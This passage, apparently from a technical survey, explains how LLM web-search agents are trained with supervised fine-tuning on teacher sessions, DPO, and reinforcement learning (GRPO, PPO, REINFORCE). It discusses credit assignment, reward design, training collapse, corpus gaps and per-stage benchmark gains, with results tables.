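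*Iris* uses $m_t$ to keep the student from learning to copy bad steps in good sessions. A judge reads each step along with its neighbours and sets $m_t$ to 0 if the step is, for example, a redundant search or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The masked step stays in the context so that later steps still make sense. The filter can mask at most 10% of the steps in a session, because a step that looks wasteful may be reasonable exploration.

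Long sessions may not fit in GPU memory. Zhou and colleagues drop the longest ones, while *QUEST* splits them. In the *QUEST* harness, a second model condenses the history into a structured summary whenever the context passes 16,000 tokens. Each stretch between two condensations becomes a separate training example that starts from the latest summary. This turned about 24,000 sessions into about 52,000 examples. The student trains on the same kind of context it will see when used, and 16 H100 GPUs can handle sessions of more than 200,000 tokens. The training sessions had at most 100 turns, but the finished agent could continue for more than 200.

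The first OpenSeeker gives the teacher and the student different contexts. The teacher sees summaries of all but the latest tool result, which helps it choose good actions. The student has to predict the same actions from the full results, so it has to learn to pick out what matters on a cluttered page. Trained on 11,700 sessions, OpenSeeker scored 29.5% on BrowseComp, compared with 10.6% for a version of MiroThinker fine-tuned on 147,000. The two agents started from different models, so the data may not explain the whole gap, but a larger dataset doesn't guarantee a better agent.

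### Learning from better and worse attempts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the student sessions to move away from as well as sessions to copy, which are all that SFT provides. Zhou and colleagues had their fine-tuned student attempt each question several times, and a judge scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst and dropped any pair whose scores were equal.

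For a better session $\tau^+$ and a worse session $\tau^-$, DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(\tau^+) - \Delta_\theta(\tau^-)]\big), \qquad \Delta_\theta(\tau) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student after SFT, $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $\Delta_\theta(\tau)$ measures how much more likely a session has become since DPO began. It starts at zero for both sessions, so every pair starts with a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss falls as the better session gains probability relative to the worse one. Once $\Delta_\theta$ is much larger for the better session than for the worse one, the pair has little further effect on training.

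DPO is an offline method because it trains on attempts recorded in advance. As the student changes, the recorded pairs become less representative of its current behavior, whereas online RL keeps generating new attempts.

DPO raised OffSeeker's scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The gains were less even at other model sizes. A 4-billion-parameter version gained 5.9 points on GAIA but only 0.4 on BrowseComp-ZH, while a 14-billion-parameter version gained 3.0 and 2.4. The DPO stage was limited to 48,000 tokens per session, compared with 128,000 for SFT, so it could not use the longest searches in full.

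DPO barely improved reports in *QUEST*. The team paired reports by rubric score, but training was unstable and the model overfitted. Their explanation is that two reports can differ in coverage, organisation and use of evidence at once, so a small difference in score may not mean that one is better. Short-answer sessions are easier to rank, because often only one of the two attempts has the right answer.

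### Can an offline agent match one trained with RL?

OffSeeker's closest competitor in Zhou and colleagues' results is WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size whose training included online RL. The researchers ran both agents themselves. XBench-DeepSearch tests agents on difficult searches, and WebWalkerQA tests them on questions that require following links through websites.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker-8B, SFT only | OffSeeker-8B, SFT and DPO | WebExplorer-8B, with RL |
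|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (text questions) | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text questions) | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |

OffSeeker wins on three benchmarks and loses on the other three. The largest gap in the table is WebExplorer's 5.2-point lead on BrowseComp-ZH. OffSeeker's 3.9-point lead on GAIA amounts to four of the 103 text questions. That is too small a lead in a single run to be statistically significant, although Zhou and colleagues say that all their improvements over the baselines are. In the paper's test of different context lengths, OffSeeker scores 56.3% on GAIA, almost five points above its main result.

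OffSeeker's lower scores on both BrowseComp sets would make sense if practice with live tools matters most in long searches, but one pair of agents can't establish that. WebExplorer also had a round of SFT, on about 13,000 sessions, so the comparison is between two complete training recipes.

OffSeeker's results support the claim that an 8-billion-parameter agent can become competitive with others of its size without online RL. They are weaker evidence for Zhou and colleagues' claim that OffSeeker also rivals 30-billion-parameter agents trained with online RL. On BrowseComp-ZH, OffSeeker narrowly beats WebSailor-32B, by 26.6% to 25.5%, but the RL-trained WebSailor-v2, with 30 billion parameters, scores 44.1%, and Tongyi DeepResearch scores 46.7%.

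OpenSeeker-v2 is better evidence for the broader claim. This 30-billion-parameter agent, fine-tuned with SFT alone on 10,600 sessions, scored 46.0% on BrowseComp and 58.1% on BrowseComp-ZH. Tongyi DeepResearch, which had further pre-training, SFT and RL, scored 43.4% and 46.7%. The scores for competing agents come from published reports and leaderboards, so differences between harnesses may account for some of the gap. Newer agents have overtaken OpenSeeker-v2. Iris-mini, which alternates SFT with RL, scores 64.7% on BrowseComp without context management, although it also starts from a newer base model.

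A student trained without RL may still benefit from its teacher's RL training. Tongyi DeepResearch, the teacher in *QUEST*, was trained with RL, so a student fine-tuned on its sessions learns some of what it learned through RL. SFT can let developers train a student without online RL, but these results don't show that equally good teachers would exist without RL.

### How much data, and how large a model?

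Shao and colleagues trained versions of DR Tulu on different fractions of their 16,000 GPT-5 sessions. Training on 5% of them, about 800 sessions, substantially improved the model's performance on long-form tasks, and these gains largely levelled off beyond 50%. Performance on short-answer tasks kept improving up to the full dataset, especially on 2Wiki, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

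A likely reason is that a few hundred examples are enough to teach a model how to write a research report: search several times, organise the findings, cite them and stop. The full dataset raised Qwen3-8B's long-form average from 31.9 to 53.9 and its short-answer average from 47.5 to 58.0. Learning to connect facts across many subjects probably takes more varied examples than learning to structure a report. OffSeeker's short-answer results also improved slowly with more data. Its SFT version scored 19.7% on BrowseComp-ZH with 2,000 sessions and 24.2% with 33,000.

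The type of session matters as well as the number. When Shao and colleagues removed the long-form sessions, scores fell sharply on every long-form benchmark. Removing the short-answer sessions left long-form scores largely unchanged but noticeably lowered scores on 2Wiki. More data didn't improve every measure, since training on the full dataset slightly lowered DR Tulu's citation scores on ScholarQA-CS2.

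*QUEST* tests how small the student can be by fine-tuning Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on the same sessions, without RL. All three were strong at finding facts. Even the 2-billion-parameter model was competitive with OpenAI's o3 on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, where o3 scored 70.5% and 24.9%. But the smallest model fell far behind the larger ones on the two report benchmarks.

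In the *QUEST* harness, GPT-5-mini summarises each web page for the small models and condenses the session history. A 2-billion-parameter student therefore mainly has to decide what to search for and when to answer, while a much stronger model does most of the reading. The student still has to organise and explain the material itself when it writes a report. *QUEST* suggests running small agents locally for private medical or legal work, but that would require replacing GPT-5-mini with a local model, which might lower the scores.

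### Copied errors and the teacher's limits

SFT reinforces a teacher's good and bad decisions equally, because it treats every token from the teacher as correct and gives each the same positive credit (*Distill Where You Fail*, 2026). If a session that reaches the right answer includes five pointless searches, the student learns to make pointless searches too. Masking steps, as in *Iris*, is one remedy, but it depends on the judge detecting the bad ones.

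Errors in reports are harder to filter out because a report has no single correct answer to check against. Shao and colleagues checked answers only for short-answer questions and kept long-form sessions if they followed the required format, so an unsupported claim in one of GPT-5's reports could end up in the training data. Stricter filters can work well. *QUEST* kept report-writing sessions only if they reached a minimum rubric score, and human reviewers approved 98 of the 100 they examined from the final dataset.

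In practice, the teacher's ability limits the student, though the student can still outscore the teacher on some benchmarks. After SFT, DR Tulu averaged 53.9 on four long-form benchmarks, while GPT-5, its teacher, averaged 51.3 with the same search tools. DR Tulu scored higher on three of the four, possibly because its training sessions were generated with a prompt that specified the research procedure and were then filtered. On the fourth, DeepResearch Bench, it scored 39.0 to GPT-5's 50.3.

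Fine-tuning can only use questions that the teacher solves at least once, because the correctness filter removes every failed session. In *QUEST*, the teacher eventually solved 5,070 of the 5,934 questions with checkable answers, and the team saved the other 864 for RL. *HybridResearcher* (2026), which trains agents to use both documents and databases, had 21,000 questions left unsolved after the SFT stage. Strict filtering for difficulty and quality left about 700 suitable for RL.

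Fine-tuning on a stronger model's sessions can make a student model worse. In *Harness-Zero*, training on the stronger model's ordinary sessions lowered the student's score on one benchmark from 31.0 to 20.0, left a second unchanged and raised a third from 26.8 to 32.1. None of the three benchmarks tests web search. One possible reason for the drop is that the student copies the start of a strategy it can't finish.

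### Situations the teacher never meets

During SFT, the student always predicts the next step from the teacher's history, so it never trains on histories that contain its own mistakes. In use, opening one wrong page or misreading a date can lead it into a situation that no training session contains, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Even small error rates add up over a long session. If a student makes an error on 1% of steps and errors are independent, the chance of completing 50 steps without one is $0.99^{50} \approx 0.60$. For 10 steps it is 0.90, and for 200 steps it is 0.13. With independent errors, a 50-step session contains 0.5 errors on average. If the first error instead makes every later step wrong too, the average is about 11.

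Real agents fall between these extremes, because many mistakes are harmless or easy to correct. A student can recover from a useless search by writing a better query, if it has learned to. But filtering can remove the sessions that teach recovery. OffSeeker's first check discards any session with a failed or empty tool result, even if the teacher handled the problem well. Checking for correct answers also removes sessions in which the teacher declined to answer, so the student sees no examples of abstention.

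According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), this mismatch is leading researchers to focus less on collecting more teacher sessions and more on getting the teacher's guidance in situations the student actually reaches. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) does this for command-line agents. The student starts a task, and the teacher takes over partway through. If the task succeeds, the student trains only on the teacher's steps. Its own earlier steps stay in the context but are masked from the loss, so it learns to continue from them, even when they are flawed, without learning to repeat them.

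*Iris* instead gets its later training sessions from the model being trained. After each round of RL, the team selects questions that the model solved in at least one attempt but in no more than half. For each question, they take the shortest successful attempt that meets a minimum number of tool calls, and fine-tune the model on it before the next round. As the model improves, the same rule selects harder questions.

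## How does reinforcement learning train a search agent, and how does it break down?

In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, including those where it opens the wrong page or misreads a date. Many studies of RL for search agents build on the recipe in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). *Search-R1* trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and answer questions with short, known answers. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The recipe has no cold start and gives no extra reward for good searches or tidy formatting.

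### One training step

A prompt tells the model to reason first and then write either a search query or an answer between special markers. After each query, the harness adds the three best passages to the context. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the harness inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. The rollout ends when the model answers or reaches its action limit.

GRPO begins with several rollouts for the same question, typically five or eight in the studies that followed. They differ because the model samples its words at random. The algorithm scores each final answer and compares it with the rest of the group. If rollout $i$ has reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

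$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose one of four rollouts answers correctly, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Some code uses the sample standard deviation instead, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.) If three of the four were correct, each of them would have an advantage of only 0.58 and the wrong one would have −1.73, so a rollout with the rarer outcome has the larger advantage in absolute value.

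The algorithm then makes the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages more likely and those in the others less likely. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability that the updated model gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, divided by the probability it had when the model generated the rollout. GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

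where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and $n_i$ is the number of tokens that the model wrote in rollout $i$. The clip function limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in the successful rollout that had probability 0.10 earns nothing further once its probability passes 0.12. A token in a failed rollout stops losing probability through this term at 0.08. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the model for drifting away from a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

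The inner sum covers only tokens that the model wrote. As in SFT, the passages from the search engine stay in the context but don't count in the objective. When Jin and colleagues tested this choice on the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven question sets was 43.1% with the passages excluded from the objective and 34.3% with them included.

That 43.1% compares with 30.4% for simple retrieval and 27.6% for a model trained with RL but no search engine. For about the first 100 training steps, the search-trained model's responses became shorter as it dropped filler words. They then grew longer because it searched more often, which added more passages to its context.

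### Groups that teach nothing

If every rollout in a group has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the answer-based part of the update. This happens when a question is too easy or too hard. If each of $G$ rollouts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all rewards are equal is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With five rollouts, that is about 6% for a question the model gets right half the time and 59% for one it gets right nine times in ten.

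As the model improves, more of its training questions become easy and more computing is wasted. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the Search-R1 recipe with a 3-billion-parameter model and five rollouts per question. By the end of training, all five rollouts received the same reward in about 75% of groups. *ARBOR* (2026) calls such groups a major bottleneck. One wrong rollout may have found most of the evidence and another none, but a reward based only on the answer gives them the same score.

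### One score for every search

Groups with mixed rewards have a different problem, called credit assignment. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the search that found the crucial page or to the sentence that misread it. Training therefore makes a good search less likely if the final answer was wrong, and makes three pointless searches more likely if the answer was right. The problem gets worse as sessions get longer.

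Averaging over many rollouts corrects some of these errors, but only if finding evidence makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose two of four rollouts find the evidence, and one of those two answers correctly. The other two find nothing, but one of them guesses correctly from memory. The correct rollouts have advantages of 1 and the wrong ones −1. The advantages of the two rollouts that found evidence add up to zero, so on balance the update doesn't favour finding evidence.

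Liu and colleagues prove the general version. Let $p_H$ be the share of rollouts in a group of $n$ that retrieve a passage containing the answer, and let $\Delta$ be their accuracy minus the accuracy of the rest. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages of the rollouts that found the answer add up to

$$\frac{n\,p_H(1-p_H)}{\sigma}\,\Delta.$$

Guessing from memory raises the accuracy of rollouts that didn't find the evidence, and misreading the evidence lowers the accuracy of rollouts that did. Either one shrinks $\Delta$, and if $\Delta$ becomes negative, training discourages the rollouts that found the evidence.

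In one run of Search-R1, 38% to 51% of the tokens in successful searches, counted up to the first passage that contained the answer, came from rollouts that later gave a wrong answer. Training raised average accuracy from 14.0% to 37.4%, but on Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions, the share of correct answers that also appeared in a retrieved passage fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. The model increasingly answered from memory, which is a serious fault in an agent that is supposed to cite sources.

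Despite this drop, the average share across all seven question sets rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, and in a 30-billion-parameter model the share rose from 89.3% to 92.3%. The measure also depends only on whether the answer's text appears, which can happen in a passage that doesn't support the answer.

### Four ways to assign credit

An obvious remedy is to add a process reward, which scores the agent's steps, to the outcome reward, which scores its answer. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding et al., 2026) compared three methods that do this with Search-R1, which uses only an outcome reward. All four methods used the same 9,000 training questions, code and search engine.

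GiGPO finds steps in different rollouts where the model was in a similar situation and compares what followed. IGPO measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer before and after each search, and rewards the increase. Tree-GRPO starts new rollouts from the middle of existing ones, so two rollouts from the same branch point differ only in what follows it.

The team tested three base models and, for two of them, varied the format for calling the search tool. In the table, "native" means the JSON-based format that these two models had learned in earlier training, and "tags" means the simpler format of Search-R1. The scores are average exact-match accuracy on five question sets.

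| Model and tool format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The plain outcome reward came first in three of the five settings. Several of the leads are tiny. Zhao and colleagues sampled four answers to each test question, which reduces noise in testing but not variation between training runs. The table is good evidence that these process rewards bring no reliable gain, and weaker evidence that the outcome reward is best.

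Tool format mattered more than most choices of reward. With the outcome reward, Qwen3-8B scored seven points higher in its native tool format. IGPO's failures may be due to its reward, which depends on the model's own estimate of the correct answer's probability. A weak model estimates this badly.

Each process reward also pushed the agent towards a particular style of search. GiGPO gives more credit to steps near the end of a rollout, and its agent learned to stop early, after an average of 1.7 searches in the test of search behaviour. Its queries found 49.6% of the needed documents, compared with 40.0% for the untrained model's queries in the same situations. IGPO can reward every search, and its agent averaged three searches, but 40% of the documents it retrieved were repeats of earlier results. The outcome-only agent's queries were slightly worse than the untrained model's at finding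 the needed documents, but only 4% of its results were repeats.

### Questions whose evidence is missing

Documents missing from the search corpus mattered more than the choice among these methods. Zhao and colleagues checked the supporting documents listed for three standard question sets against the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 and many later agents use, and found 295,331 missing. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 lacked evidence the agent would need.

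The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts with equal rewards, so these questions did little harm when the agent always failed them. But the outcome-only agent answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. On 831 of those, every rollout was correct, so the rewards were again equal. The other 866 produced groups with mixed rewards, which changed the model. In these cases, training may have rewarded lucky guesses from memory, although some rollouts could have found the same fact in another article. The three process rewards had the same problem, with 698 to 890 mixed groups each.

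The team added the missing documents and trained all four agents again. When tested with the repaired corpus, the retrained agents scored 2 to 6 points higher than the originals. The gain was largest for the outcome reward, from 43.7% to 49.5%. The repair also changed the ranking of the four methods. When the original corpus was used for both training and testing, the outcome reward ranked third, and all the methods scored within about a point of each other.

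In a further test, the team dropped the 3,321 questions from training instead of repairing them. The outcome-only agent then scored about 46% whichever corpus it trained on. Dropping the questions recovered a little under half of the gain from 43.7% to 49.5%. The rest probably came from having 3,321 more usable questions. For a builder who can't repair a corpus, discarding the questions that can't be answered from it is an easy partial fix.

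### Credit for the search that found the evidence

Two later studies had better results with process credit. Both assigned credit for a search by directly checking the text it retrieved.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (*Beyond Outcome Rewards*, 2026) built 14,000 questions from facts whose source passages they knew were in the corpus. One question is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The agent needs three facts: who the monarch was, who his father was, and the father's dynasty. A search that finds passages for only the first and third facts covers two-thirds of the evidence but misses the link between them.

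Qwen3-4B was trained in several ways with the same questions and training budget. The scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, averaged over seven question sets.

| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 51.25 |
| Evidence found, added to the reward for the whole rollout | 52.64 |
| Evidence found, credited to searches in the wrong rollouts | 52.22 |
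| Evidence found, credited to the search that found it | 54.34 |

The best version gained 3.09 points, and 4.81 on multi-hop questions. Shuffling the same credits among rollouts removed about two-thirds of the gain, so it matters that the right search gets the credit. A simpler signal, which only checks whether a search retrieved the final answer, gained about 2.3 points and doesn't need a list of supporting passages.

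This study also casts doubt on the idea that process rewards are useful mainly for groups with equal outcomes. The score fell by 2.27 points when Huang and colleagues applied the credit only to those groups, but by 0.32 points when they applied it only to groups with unequal outcomes.

Liu and colleagues tried a gentler correction that changes each token's advantage by at most 10%. It reduces the penalty on a search that found the answer in a rollout that later failed, and it reduces the credit for a correct answer that ignored evidence the agent could have found. Accuracy rose from 37.4% to 43.1% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 46.3% to 52.6% in the 30-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the share of correct answers that appeared in retrieved passages rose from 76.9% to 93.4%. However, they trained on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the correction may have helped partly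 by limiting the damage from questions that copy has no evidence for, and a test on the repaired corpus would show whether it did.

These results don't contradict the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, because the methods are different. Together, they suggest that process credit helps when a builder can directly check what a search found, and is unreliable when it is based on indirect signs of progress. Even with direct checks, it mostly improves the search. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the agent trained with process credit retrieved 32.0% of the needed evidence, compared with 27.5% for the outcome-only agent, but its answers were no better when both had found the same amount.

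### When the agent stops answering

An RL run can improve steadily for hundreds of steps before its reward collapses to nearly zero. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced one kind of collapse to the reward function in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*.

Many builders replace exact match with F1, which measures word overlap. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. It gives partial credit to some answers that exact match would reject. If the reference is "Pagan" and the agent answers "Pagan dynasty", the answer scores 0.67. But the wrong answer "Queen Elizabeth I" also scores 0.67 when the reference is "Queen Elizabeth II".

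When Xu and colleagues trained with F1, the score eventually dropped sharply. The agent's accuracy on the questions it answered stayed about the same, but it answered fewer and fewer of them. They call this answer avoidance. Their remedy subtracts 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searches and another 0.1 if it never answers:

$$R = \text{F1} - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no answer}].$$

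With these penalties training was stable, and the agents outscored those trained with exact match.

| Reward in training | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

On the larger model, the advantage over an exact-match reward is only 0.7 points when exact match is also the evaluation metric. The comparison doesn't show whether adding the same penalties would improve the exact-match reward.

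Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to silence and a wrong answer both scoring zero, so the agent has no incentive to answer. This explanation is incomplete, because the same is true of exact match, which didn't collapse in this way. If anything, F1 gives more reason to answer, since a wrong answer often earns partial credit. The penalty works, but it remains unclear why F1 in particular leads to silence. The penalty also discourages justified abstention, because it makes a wrong guess score better than silence in every case.

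### Reasoning that grows until training fails

Collapse can also begin in the reasoning. The Search-R1 prompt requires the model to reason between special tags whenever it receives new information. When Xu and colleagues used this prompt with the exact-match reward, the number of reasoning tags rose sharply as performance collapsed. At first, the model wrote empty or repetitive reasoning before searching, but its searches were otherwise normal. Later it failed to search properly, or wrote that it could not answer.

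In the ten steps before the collapse, the correlation between a rollout's number of tags and its reward was 0.43, compared with about −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues think the model learned to add more tags because they happened to accompany success. This is the credit problem again, since the reward for a correct answer reinforces every tag that came before it, useful or not. A correlation over ten steps can't prove that this caused the collapse.

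They then wrote a prompt that doesn't ask for explicit reasoning. Training no longer collapsed, and accuracy rose from 40.3% to 42.2% with the 7-billion-parameter model and from 28.9% to 29.7% with the 3-billion one. The result may well depend on the questions, most of which need only one or two searches, so it is weak evidence about tasks in which the agent has to weigh conflicting sources.

### Correct answers that become less likely

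GRPO can also collapse because of how it treats failed rollouts. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, tracked the probability that the model gives to correct rollouts, which training is supposed to raise. In their example run, this probability stayed flat at first, then fell slowly between steps 60 and 120, even though the reward was still rising. After about step 120, the probability fell steeply, the size of the updates exploded and the run collapsed.

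Correct and failed rollouts often begin the same way. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of failed rollouts retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout. When GRPO makes these failed rollouts less likely, it also makes the good first search less likely. The effect is strongest when the model already gives the failed rollout a low probability, because low-probability tokens cause larger updates, which lower their probability further.

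Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when an update makes an acceptable action less likely. For each token $k$ in an action, let $\delta_k$ be the drop in its log-probability. The penalty is

$$\mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_k \delta_k > 0\Big] \sum_k \max(0, \delta_k),$$

and it covers only rollouts whose advantage is zero or positive. Without it, training collapsed within 300 steps on all four models they tried, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. With a weight of 0.2 on the penalty, none of the four collapsed. A weight of 0.01 only delayed the collapse, from about step 200 to step 220.

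With stabilised training, the 7-billion-parameter base model reached 48.0% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for the best published GRPO result from before a collapse. The stabilised agents also scored higher than published agents trained with process rewards, including Tree-GRPO. This supports the view that an outcome reward can work well once training is stable, although the competing scores come from other teams' runs.

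### PPO, GRPO or REINFORCE?

GRPO is one of several algorithms that can train a search agent. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Jin and colleagues used for their main results, trains a second model to predict the reward and compares each actual reward with the prediction. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, uses the reward directly, without a comparison. Xu and colleagues trained agents with all three algorithms, using the exact-match reward and the prompt without explicit reasoning.

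| Algorithm | Compares the reward with | 7B accuracy | 7B searches per question | 3B accuracy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A trained prediction | 42.2% | 1.97 | 29.7% | Stable |
| GRPO | The group's average | 43.3% | 1.44 | 31.5% | Often collapsed |
| REINFORCE | Nothing | 43.7% | 1.35 | 32.8% | Stable |

The accuracy differences on the larger model are small, but the stability result matches that of Jin and colleagues, who also saw GRPO learn faster than PPO and then collapse, while PPO remained stable. However, the PPO agent in this test searched inefficiently, making about two searches whether a question needed one or several.

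Xu and colleagues attribute GRPO's instability to noise in the group average. The account by Deng and colleagues suggests another reason. In plain REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, a failed rollout has zero weight, so the update doesn't make the good searches in it less likely. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it is an inference that needs a separate experiment to test it.

Using fresh rollouts may matter as much as the formula. To save time, builders often generate a large batch of rollouts and update the model several times before generating more, so the later updates use rollouts from an outdated version of the model. Zhao and colleagues raised the batch from 32 questions to 512 while keeping each update at 16. With the outcome reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 49.5% to 43.1%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's did not consistently decline.

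Xu and colleagues combined REINFORCE, the new prompt and F1 with penalties to train an agent they call Search-R1++. It scored 44.2% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 33.1% with the 3-billion one, compared with 40.3% and 28.9% for their own run of Search-R1. Jin and colleagues had reported 43.1% for the larger Search-R1 model. The two teams' runs of the same recipe therefore differed by 2.8 points, more than two-thirds of the 3.9-point improvement from Search-R1++.

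### Longer searches, the live web and reports

The studies by Xu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, fixed copies of Wikipedia and questions with short answers. Their agents usually search one to three times. An agent on BrowseComp may take dozens of steps, so a single final score covers far more decisions. A process reward that adds nothing on Wikipedia questions might help on such longer tasks. *Beyond Outcome Rewards: Step-Level Self-Distilled Policy Optimization for Deep Search Agents* (2026) notes that none of the earlier process-reward methods it reviews had been tested on tasks of this kind.

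Allowing more searches does not by itself raise accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit from 4 tool calls to 32 in both training and testing, accuracy with the outcome reward fell from 49.5% to 43.3%. GiGPO and IGPO also lost about four to five points. The questions rarely need more than eight searches, so the higher limit added instability and brought little benefit. The team did not test on the live web because it could not afford to pay for every search across roughly 100 runs.

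In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the live web, with up to ten turns per question. Replacing the F1 reward with verdicts from a small Gemini judge substantially improved the agent. They also found rewards for correct formatting unnecessary, as Search-R1 had suggested.

They replaced GRPO with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that compares each reward with the average of the other rollouts in the group. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful rollout gets an advantage of 1 and the others get −0.33. RLOO learned from fewer samples than GRPO. They attribute this, based on their tests, to its use of fresh rollouts, which agrees with the batch-size result on Qwen3-8B. Together with better training data and a harness that lets the agent recover from malformed tool calls, these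 changes raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks from 61.4% to 71.1%. Accuracy rose from 26.2% to 49.2% on GAIA, but only from 1.9% to 6.2% on BrowseComp. Another Gemini model graded the tests, so the agent may have learned some of that family's preferences, although a manual check of 100 of the grader's decisions found strong agreement.

*Dr.Credit* (2026) provides some early evidence that process credit helps train agents that write reports, where the outcome reward is a rubric score. Its method rewards individual research steps for finding evidence relevant to rubric items. Removing that credit lowered the average score on three benchmarks by 3.5 points. Removing the outcome reward from the research steps, while keeping the process credit, lowered it by 2.3 points.

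## How much does each training stage add to the same model?

Two finished agents usually differ in base model, training questions, tools and harness, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of SFT or RL. It is better to compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model's weights saved at different points in training. If the harness and benchmarks stay the same, the difference in score between consecutive checkpoints is how much the stage between them added.

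That difference still depends on the order of the stages. If SFT has already taught a model to search several times before it answers, RL can't add that habit. The gain from RL after SFT is therefore not a measure of what RL would add to the same model without SFT.

### DR Tulu gains from both stages

Shao and colleagues scored DR Tulu's base model, Qwen3-8B, before research training, after SFT on GPT-5's sessions, and after RL on open questions. All three versions used the same search tools.

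| Benchmark | Untrained | After SFT | After RL | SFT gain | RL gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 57.2 | 72.3 | 88.3 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 5.9 | 38.1 | 52.8 | 32.2 | 14.7 |
| ResearchQA | 46.3 | 68.5 | 75.7 | 22.2 | 7.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 18.2 | 39.0 | 45.4 | 20.8 | 6.4 |
| **Long-form average** | 31.9 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 22.0 | 11.7 |
| SimpleQA | 70.5 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
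| 2Wiki | 44.0 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 22.5 | 2.4 |
| WebWalkerQA | 27.9 | 31.9 | 39.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| **Short-answer average** | 47.5 | 58.0 | 61.3 | 10.5 | 3.3 |

SFT produced about two-thirds of the total gain on long-form tasks and three-quarters of the gain on short-answer tasks. But its share on long-form tasks depends on the starting point. On DeepResearch Bench, the untrained model scored 33.3 with simple retrieval. Measured from that score, SFT added only 5.7 points, slightly less than RL did. Much of the SFT gain on that benchmark recovered points the model had lost when it took control of its searches.

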